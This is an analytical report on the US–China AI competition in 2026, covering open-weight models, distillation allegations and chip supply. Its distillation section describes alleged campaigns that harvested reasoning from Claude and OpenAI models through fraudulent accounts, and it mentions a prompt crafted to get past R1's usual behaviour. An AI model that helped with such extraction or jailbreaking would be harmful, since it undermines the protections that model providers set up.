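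Financial pressure could lead more Chinese labs to keep their best models closed. Interconnects AI expected Chinese labs to run into funding difficulties before their American rivals, perhaps by the end of 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. If they do close their best models, China could lose its lead among open models while its labs get closer to the frontier.

### From open-weight leadership to the frontier

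Leading in open-weight models implies that China has closed the frontier gap only if the best open-weight models match the best models of any kind, which is the point in dispute. In June 2026, Kimi K2.6 was about six points ahead of the best American open model on the Artificial Analysis index, but at the end of April it had been about six points behind the closed GPT-5.5. The open-weight lead can also change without any lab getting better or worse at building models. China would lose it if Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, and the lead would grow if Nvidia, Meta and Amazon stopped publishing theirs.

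The lag of China's best open-weight model sets an upper limit on China's lag behind the public frontier, because China's best model must be at least as good as the best one its labs have published. Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag at four months in early 2026, or six by a stricter count. If Chinese labs had better closed models, China's lag was shorter.

Wide use could help Chinese labs catch up, since outsiders improve the models for free. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama. When it was the best open model, researchers in both countries experimented on it, and their findings influenced later models. Qwen now has that role. Chinese labs also build on each other's published work. Jin and colleagues found that the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official releases, but the gain was smallest for large models, the ones that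 compete at the frontier.

Interconnects AI, however, makes a good case that closed labs will pull ahead because they can learn from customers who use their agents for real work. When a company runs Qwen on its own servers, Alibaba normally sees none of that work, so it can't learn from it. A developer can therefore learn less from a billion downloads than from a much smaller number of paying customers.

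Open-weight leadership matters even if it never brings China to the frontier. Governments that want to control their own AI systems will mostly have to start from open models, as Lambert argues, and so will many businesses outside the richest countries. The best model they can run and adapt may matter more to them than the best model in the world. Leading in open weights also gives Chinese developers influence over the tools and habits that others develop around their models.

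That influence could outlast the lead in capability, because many organisations install an open model once and never replace it. Interconnects AI forecast in mid-2026 that adoption of American open models would slowly recover relative to Chinese ones from early 2027, citing Gemma 4 and Nemotron as early signs.

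## How much Chinese models owe to distillation from American ones

American companies and officials accuse Chinese labs of catching up partly through distillation, which here means training their models on the outputs of American ones. If the accusation is true, the Chinese models' scores stay the same, but they are weaker evidence that Chinese labs could keep up on their own.

### How distillation works

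In the original method, which three Google researchers published in 2015, a large "teacher" model and a smaller "student" read the same text. At each point the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the student to match the whole list by reducing this error:

error = −sum over all tokens of (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and the teacher gives "mat" a probability of 60%, "floor" 25% and "sofa" 10%. An ordinary training text contains only one of these continuations, so a student would have to train on many similar sentences to learn that the others are plausible. It can learn about all three at once from the teacher's probabilities. A conference rejected the paper, according to Quanta Magazine, but engineers adopted the idea as models became expensive to run. One early result was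 DistilBERT, a smaller version of a Google language model.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that a customer of a paid service can't use this method, because the service returns text and not the full list of probabilities. Estimating the probabilities from repeated answers would be impractical, because it would take about 900 samples to get the 10% for "sofa" right to within about a percentage point, and "sofa" is only one token in one sentence.

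Labs with only paid access to the stronger model therefore use a simpler method, in which they collect questions, have that model answer them, discard the bad answers, and fine-tune their own model to predict the remaining answers token by token. Researchers often call this training on synthetic data, but in the dispute between the two countries "distillation" nearly always means this method.

A stronger model can also grade the student's own answers against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning then trains the student towards the kinds of answers that got high grades. This is most useful when no mechanical check exists. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of translating a whole codebase into another programming language, where only a very capable model can check whether every feature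 still works. Labs also use stronger models to remove errors and duplicates from training data they already have.

### What a student can and cannot learn

DeepSeek demonstrated distillation when it released R1, by fine-tuning several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results. The 32-billion-parameter version, about a twentieth of R1's total size, scored 72.6% on the AIME, against R1's 79.8%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97.3%. But it scored only 33.8% on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. A way of working through problems seems to transfer to a small model much better than knowledge does.

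The teacher's written reasoning matters a good deal in distillation, because an answer alone teaches the student little about how to reach it. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks and found that those given a teacher's exact reasoning did better than those given summaries of it. OpenAI and Google hide their models' full reasoning from customers, probably partly to make distillation harder.

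Copying another model's responses can't replace reinforcement learning, however, which trains a model on responses it has written itself. A response from Claude may be one the model being trained would hardly ever produce, so it is of little use at this stage. Generating the model's own responses uses most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, according to Interconnects. A lab also has to build the practice tasks and the software that marks them.

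Distillation is also unreliable. Interconnects describes cases in which training on a teacher model's answers unexpectedly made the student model worse. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert writes that the best teacher is often a smaller, less obvious model rather than the strongest available.

### The allegations

The first accusations concerned R1. In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's developer service, according to Just Security. When DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning, and in February 2026 it presented its case to a House committee.

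Anthropic made a much more specific accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the Shanghai company MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three targeted Claude's reasoning or its skill at coding and using tools, and DeepSeek also used Claude as a judge for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

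Anthropic said it had "high confidence" about who was behind each campaign. It described its evidence, which included network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but did not publish the records. It also used the findings to argue for export controls on chips, which Amodei and Clark had also argued for earlier. It wrote that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

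On 23 April the White House issued a memorandum in which its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that capabilities gained through distillation might not last as American companies got better at detecting it (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). In a June letter, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it had seen, with more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026)). After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 to improve K3.

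On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on six companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists what the agencies allege:

- DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024.
- Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models since mid-2025.
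- Alibaba had distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen.
- MiniMax had extracted reasoning and data for reinforcement learning.
- StepFun, another Shanghai company, had taken reasoning and coding capabilities in late 2025 and early 2026.
- Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026.

The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models. They were more cautious about the state's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

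OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* followed on 30 September. In the first week of July, the company had first observed an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning. It linked a core part of the activity to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

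### The replies

DeepSeek gave the most detailed answer, in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*. The company said it pre-trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly, but said it had not deliberately added any such material during the last phase of pre-training.

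*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) includes a conversation in which R1, after a prompt designed to get past its usual behaviour, describes itself as "an AI developed by OpenAI". R1 could have picked this up from ChatGPT answers on the web that ended up in its training data, or DeepSeek may have fine-tuned it on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek's statement covers only the pre-training of one base model. It does not cover the fine-tuning of later models, and distilled answers are most useful in fine-tuning.

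R1-Zero is a stronger defence because DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning alone, without example solutions from any other model. DeepSeek therefore did not need o1's hidden reasoning to produce a reasoning model. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) quotes an outside researcher as saying the evidence was now "fairly clear" that pure reinforcement learning could achieve very high performance.

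Moonshot replied to the accusations about K3 by attributing the model's gains to original design work, including a new optimiser and new forms of attention, according to a column on the Chinese site DoNews. Nobody can copy such components from a chatbot's answers. But a better architecture makes a model learn more efficiently from any data, including the outputs of American models, so Moonshot could have used both.

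The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April memorandum's claims "pure slander" (PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*), and in September its spokesman Liu Chang described the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Chinese officials have also defended distillation itself, reportedly describing it in July 2026 talks as a standard technique (Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

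On that point the two governments partly agree. In announcing their advisory, the American agencies called distillation "a legitimate and useful technique" (Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*). They object to unauthorised use on a large scale. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. Breaking a company's terms is not in itself illegal, though using false identities might break other laws. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that American export controls did not cover the practice either. A bill to punish it passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in April, according to CNAS.

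According to Interconnects, American academics and small labs debated for years whether the same terms allowed them to train on ChatGPT's answers, and nobody took action against them.

### The volume alleged

Anthropic counted exchanges, while developers measure training data in tokens. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives these totals:

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
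|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion |

Even Alibaba's total equals only about 1–2% of the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. But fine-tuning sets are much smaller. CNAS cites an estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for R1's, and Interconnects gives 20 billion for Olmo 3, an American open model. MiniMax and Alibaba could each have built many fine-tuning sets of these sizes from the alleged exchanges, and Moonshot could have built at least one.

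DeepSeek could not have done this with only the exchanges Anthropic counted. CNAS argues that the tokens Anthropic reported, even divided among the three companies, exceeded R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". An equal split would give each company about 8 to 21 times as many tokens as that set contained, roughly one order of magnitude, and DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. According to Interconnects, DeepSeek's use of Claude would have a negligible effect on V4 and was probably the work of a small team.

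These totals could be too low, because Anthropic could count only the campaigns it detected against Claude, and the agencies accuse DeepSeek of using three other American model families as well. They could also be too high, because 10,000 tokens per exchange is a guess and a lab will discard much of what it collects. In long tasks, an exchange may also repeat most of the previous one, which would add to the count without adding new training material.

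### How much it helps

Epoch AI made one of the few estimates of how much distillation helps. It guessed, with low confidence, that distillation lets a lab reach similar broad capabilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. If the reduction were fourfold, a lab with 10% of its rival's computing power would in effect have 40%.

The evidence on how much Chinese models owe to distillation is indirect. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though other improvements must have contributed. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from larger ones, and in blind votes people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 would have been expected to beat the best Chinese model on Arena at the same rate in March 2026. But Epoch notes that the mini models do quite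 a bit worse on some other benchmarks, especially those that require a lot of knowledge. A distilled model can therefore come close to its teacher in blind votes without matching it in general.

CNAS argues more broadly that distillation matters. The accused companies are skilled, well funded and in fierce competition, so they would be unlikely to run such large campaigns if they gained nothing. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has said that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". China's industry for producing expert training data is also less developed than America's, which may leave its labs more dependent on American models. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that distillation helps, but not for calling it "the core" of Chinese development, since a company might well pay for a shortcut that saves it only a few weeks.

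*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that people overstate how much distillation helps. It says distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point for reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains in capability. American labs get the same kind of start by paying human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese labs could hire experts too, but copying from a model is cheaper and faster. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, and so has direct experience of the method and some reason to defend it.

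Lambert agrees that distillation matters less as labs spend more on reinforcement learning. He thinks it helps most when a lab enters a new field where American models are far ahead, such as the difficult physics problems in CritPt. A first set of good answers can then get training started, but the model still needs much more work to become competitive.

Lambert also doubts the accusation that Moonshot used Fable 5 to build K3. Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, which left little time to collect answers, train on them and test the result. Moonshot could have learned from earlier Claude models, but the timing makes it hard to attribute K3's near parity with Fable 5 to copying that model.

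Some analysts have looked for signs of distillation in the pace of progress. scaling01 found that the leading Chinese labs' scores on the Artificial Analysis index began rising faster than American labs' scores between August and October 2025. That timing roughly matches the agencies' dates for several of the campaigns. But scaling01 also lists other explanations, including that following is easier than leading and that these tests are easy to train for. scaling01 doesn't claim to know how much distillation contributed.

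Nobody outside the labs can directly measure how much distillation has helped Chinese models. According to CNAS, an analyst would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would require the lab's own model and data and could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Reuters reported that an American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

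### Weak hacking scores as a trace

Kimi K3 did much worse on offensive cybersecurity than on coding, and The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a training set built from Claude's answers would contain few examples of hacking. A model trained on those answers could match Claude on ordinary software work without learning Claude's most dangerous skills.

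The explanation is plausible for K3 but fits other Chinese models less well. CAISI put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about six months behind in general capability and only four months behind in cybersecurity, although the agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling American models too. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) tested models on ten undisclosed security flaws, including one at a major American bank. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus both outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, the model they were allegedly distilled from. Ten flaws is a small sample, however, and the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still beat GLM-5.1.

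Lebovic's results also count against the White House's claim that distilled models only appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks, because the private flaws were not in any benchmark that Z.ai could have trained on. A distilled model can overtake its teacher in some areas because it goes on to learn from its own practice. Interconnects gives the example of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model, which was for a time better than the larger Opus, probably thanks to good distillation from Opus.

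Poor results on unfamiliar tests are also unreliable evidence of distillation. Chinese models have often done well on software and science benchmarks and badly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2. CNAS, which wants tougher action against distillation, concedes that this pattern is equally consistent with Chinese labs spending limited resources on the most profitable skills.

### The quiet months of autumn 2026

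After the summer releases, Chinese labs had a quiet spell while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released several leading models. The DoNews columnist wrote on 26 October that many people connected the quiet spell with Anthropic's tighter defences against distillation. On this view, Chinese progress had stalled because American companies had stopped Chinese labs from distilling their models.

A pause of this length is not unusual, however. DeepSeek updated V4 Pro on 13 August, and Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro ten weeks later, on 23 October. K3.1 Pro came 99 days after K3, which came 87 days after K2.6. The lull looked long mainly because American labs were releasing models so quickly.

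The columnist considered K3.1 Pro the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. Moonshot had raised its score on the Artificial Analysis index by 11 points after the defences went up, mainly through reinforcement learning, the stage at which another model's answers are least useful.

But distillation may still have contributed to K3.1 Pro. Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier. The campaign that OpenAI linked to the company began in early July, too late to have contributed much to K3 but early enough to contribute to K3.1 Pro. By late October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that Chinese labs, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, wanted to extract the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September.

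OpenAI's tests suggest that its defences were still weak then. According to O'Shei, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November, after K3.1 Pro. The tests covered only one kind of extraction and didn't include ordinary answers, which customers still receive. Even so, they mean that neither the lull nor K3.1 Pro shows what happens when Chinese labs lose access to American reasoning. Chinese models that begin post-training after November 2026 will be better evidence, if labs don't rely on material they already have.

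### Whether China could have closed the gap alone

The size of the gap and the reasons for it are separate questions. If K3.1 Pro can complete a programming task, it can do so whether Moonshot's training data came from Claude, paid experts or its own experiments. Distillation distorts measurements of the gap only if it raises benchmark scores more than performance on other work. Tests with unpublished questions can check for that, even if nobody knows where the data came from.

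Without distilling American models, Chinese labs would probably still have built strong models, but later or at greater cost. R1-Zero shows that DeepSeek could train a reasoning model without a teacher model's solutions, and Chinese labs have clearly mastered large-scale reinforcement learning. They would still have had to pay for more human experts or use scarce computing power to generate their own data. Epoch's estimate of a several-fold saving implies that the delay could have been substantial, but nobody has a reliable figure for how long it would have been.

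How much a model owes to distillation probably also varies by company. By Anthropic's figures, DeepSeek hardly used Claude, while MiniMax and Alibaba used it heavily. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. Alibaba is one of those large companies, so heavy use of Claude doesn't necessarily mean that a lab had no alternative.

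American labs don't develop their models alone either. They read the papers in which Chinese labs explain their methods, and they can examine the published weights. But a lab that relies on a rival's best model has to wait for the rival to release it. Distillation can therefore help Chinese labs stay within a few months of American ones, but it is a poor way to take the lead, and it becomes less useful if American companies wait longer to release their strongest models.

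Stopping distillation from American models now would not undo what Chinese labs have already gained from it. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, other labs can distil from that model by the original method, which uses its full output probabilities, without access to an American service.

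## What limited computing power does to Chinese labs

Perhaps the best-known number in the debate over Chinese AI is $5.576 million, the cost DeepSeek gave for training V3, the model underneath R1. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates it by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, and teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. With that many chips, the whole job would take about 57 days.

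The figure covers only the final, successful training run. DeepSeek notes that it excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design and data, which would include any failed runs. Because the figure is based on rental prices, it also leaves out salaries and the purchase of hardware. At $30,000 a chip, the cluster's chips alone would have cost about $61 million. In post-training, DeepSeek also distilled V3 partly from an early R1-series model, and the cost table has no line for training that model. DeepSeek was open about what it counted, so the figure misleads only when people compare it with an American lab's whole budget.

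### Estimating training compute

Rental prices change, so analysts usually compare training runs by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A standard approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, about two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

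Dividing the result by DeepSeek's claimed pre-training hours gives about 340 trillion operations per chip per second, roughly 35% of the H800's top speed for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. That is the upper end of the range that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume for pre-training at two other Chinese companies. V3 also did much of its arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, so the claimed hours are believable. DeepSeek did not need better chips for this run, though it may have had 50,000 of them, as Alexandr Wang said in January 2025.

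The table compares V3 with later models and with GPT-4. Most of the estimates and confidence labels are Epoch AI's. The V4-Pro figure comes from applying the formula to DeepSeek's published numbers. Moonshot AI has not published the number of training tokens for Kimi K3, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) assumed 35 trillion in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Their estimate is 24 × 10^24, while the simple formula gives 22 × 10^24.

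| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | December 2024 | 3.4 | Confident |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 15 | Speculative |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 | Likely |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | China | April 2026 | 9.7 | Formula only |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 22–24 | Token count guessed |
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 21 | Likely |
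| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | February 2025 | 33 | Likely |
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 350 | Likely |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 500 | Speculative |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative |

If these estimates are right, Moonshot trained K3 with about as much computing power as OpenAI had used for GPT-4 more than three years earlier. GPT-5 took about 16 times as much computing power as Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later.

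Even so, the size of the final training run is a poor guide to how good a model will be. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used perhaps 120 times as much compute as K2 Thinking but scored only about two points higher on Epoch's capability index. GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with about an eighth of its compute.

### Where the computing power goes

Labs spend most of their research computing power on things other than final runs. They test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimated the split for OpenAI in 2024, and for MiniMax and Z.ai from the documents those two companies filed before listing in Hong Kong:

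| Company | Research and development compute, over one year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

DeepSeek was not in the study. But if final training runs took a similar share of its spending, the $5.6 million cost of V3's final run would imply that it spent about $25 million to $58 million on research computing in total. That is still very little by American standards.

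Reinforcement learning takes a growing part of the budget. It accounted for almost none of V3's cost, but Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro from K3 mainly by doing much more of it. It also uses chips inefficiently, because most of the time goes to generating answers one token at a time, and chips can do far less arithmetic per second during this than during pre-training.

The remaining demand for computing power comes from users. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and stopped selling new consumer subscriptions within days. According to TechNode (2026), requests in the first 48 hours far exceeded the company's projections and brought its computing cluster close to its limit, so Moonshot reserved its available capacity for existing subscribers. The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out* adds that the company planned to reopen subscriptions gradually.

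The halt illustrates how a lab with few chips must choose between using them to serve customers and using them to train its next model. If it turns customers away, it also loses revenue that could have paid for more chips. The halt does not by itself prove a national chip shortage, because any lab can underestimate demand for a popular model.

Chinese labs can partly get around this limit by publishing their models' weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* argues that an open release lets a developer benefit from other companies' computing power, because those companies can run the model for their own customers. This became possible for K3 at the end of July. But the companies hosting the model then collect much of the revenue.

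### American chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but in January 2026 it loosened the rules for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved them from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 is from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which is older than the Blackwell chips that American labs were buying by then. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

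In the quarter ending 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, without explaining why (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

Beijing was also holding up large-scale imports of the chips. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without approval because the Chinese government wants companies to depend less on American technology. Several big internet companies had each received only about 10,000. Chinese buyers also face contradictory rules. Tom's Hardware noted that they may use licensed H200s only inside China, while Beijing has told companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations.

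Some Chinese companies got around American chip controls by renting chips abroad. Until November 2026, a Chinese lab could pay to use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, because the controls covered shipments of chips but not remote use of them. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers, is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. There is no reliable public count of smuggled chips, so every estimate of China's total computing power is uncertain.

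A new American rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and DeepSeek's V3 cluster was almost three times that size. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

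### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent in processing power to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's is equivalent to 23 million, so Huawei produces just under 4% as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts shipments of Google's chips at about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

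An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's output for 2026. At least in the short term, much of China's shortage is therefore Beijing's choice.

Memory is Huawei's main bottleneck. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips, and Chinese companies make little of it. Epoch estimates that in 2026 only about 240,000 Ascend chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, about 510,000 will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and the other 750,000 will use a slower type. Epoch expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. If Huawei relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

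The largest Chinese sites are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, which is 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. DeepSeek reportedly plans a one-gigawatt site in the same region and a large order of Huawei chips to fill it (The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*). If the site had Horinger's ratio of computing power to electricity, it would take more than half of Huawei's 2026 chip output.

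Chinese companies can train large models on domestic chips. The delivery company Meituan said it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 such chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham found the claim technically plausible and calculated that the run used about 10^25 FLOP and took perhaps 33 days. The model was competent but well below the frontier.

They also estimated that an Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascend chips when serving users, and of eight to ten when training a frontier model. A cluster of 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could pre-train a model like K3 in about 49 days, while the same number of GB300s would take about five. That is slow but feasible, and labs can reduce the difference by using Huawei chips for routine work and saving their Nvidia chips for training, as DeepSeek and Moonshot appear to do. Epoch AI expects Chinese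 developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented.

### What Chinese lab leaders say

Chinese lab leaders mostly say the shortage is real. "We knew we didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute," Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at Davos in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Zhang said this had forced the company to focus on basic research and efficiency.

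Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, cites minutes of an investor meeting at which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly attributed all the differences between China and the US in talent, models and applications to computing power. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. It believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their computing power.

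Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes. But according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, DeepSeek paused its next fundraising partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments to investors (Fortune, 2026). This suggests that at least some of the remarks were genuine.

The estimate of 12 to 18 months is much longer than the three to six months that DeepSeek's researchers had published with V4 in April. Liang may have been counting models that American labs had not released. He was also asking investors for money to buy computing power, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage.

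Liang's reported answers are also somewhat inconsistent. In the transcript translated by The Low Down, he says the gap in post-training comes mainly from high-quality labelled data, which American labs started collecting earlier, and that neither money nor chips limit how fast DeepSeek can catch up. He also says too many Chinese companies are building the same kind of model, which spreads the country's chips thinly. Both problems would remain if Washington lifted its export controls.

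A lack of money also limits Chinese labs, as the 23-fold difference Stanford found between American and Chinese private investment suggests. DeepSeek raised about $7 billion in its first outside funding round, while Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch. Export controls make chips scarcer and more expensive for Chinese labs, but most of these labs could not match American spending even without the controls.

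### Why less computing power should mean a longer lag

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) rated China and a group of rich democracies as level in AI models, but the democracies as dominant in chips and cloud computing. Many people think China cannot stay level in models, because labs with far more computing power can train larger models and test more ideas. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China's chip shortage will get worse because the country's demand is growing exponentially. A week before Moonshot announced K3, SemiAnalysis, as quoted by The Decoder, wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier".

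The argument can be made more exact. Suppose a model's capability depends on effective compute, meaning the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the lab's methods. A lab with less of it will reach a given level later:

lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

If computing power grows fourfold a year and better methods make it three times as effective each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. At that rate, Liang's ratio of 20 to 1 would put the follower log 20 ÷ log 12 = 1.2 years behind, or about 14 months. The growth rates are rough, but the result falls within Liang's own range of 12 to 18 months.

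On these assumptions, a constant disadvantage in computing power produces a constant lag. The lag grows only if the ratio grows, and it grows slowly, because each doubling of the ratio adds just over three months. So the lag could stay stable even if computing power matters a great deal. If the American advantage had grown from 20:1 to 30:1 over a year, the lag would have grown by about two months, which is within the margin of error of most published estimates.

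The formula predicts a longer lag than most tests find. Epoch's average for Chinese models was seven months, and K3 was four to five months behind on the same index when it came out. At twelvefold growth a year, a six-month lag corresponds to a ratio of only 3.5 to 1. If the true ratio is 20 to 1, something else makes up for a factor of nearly six.

### Efficiency and the ease of following

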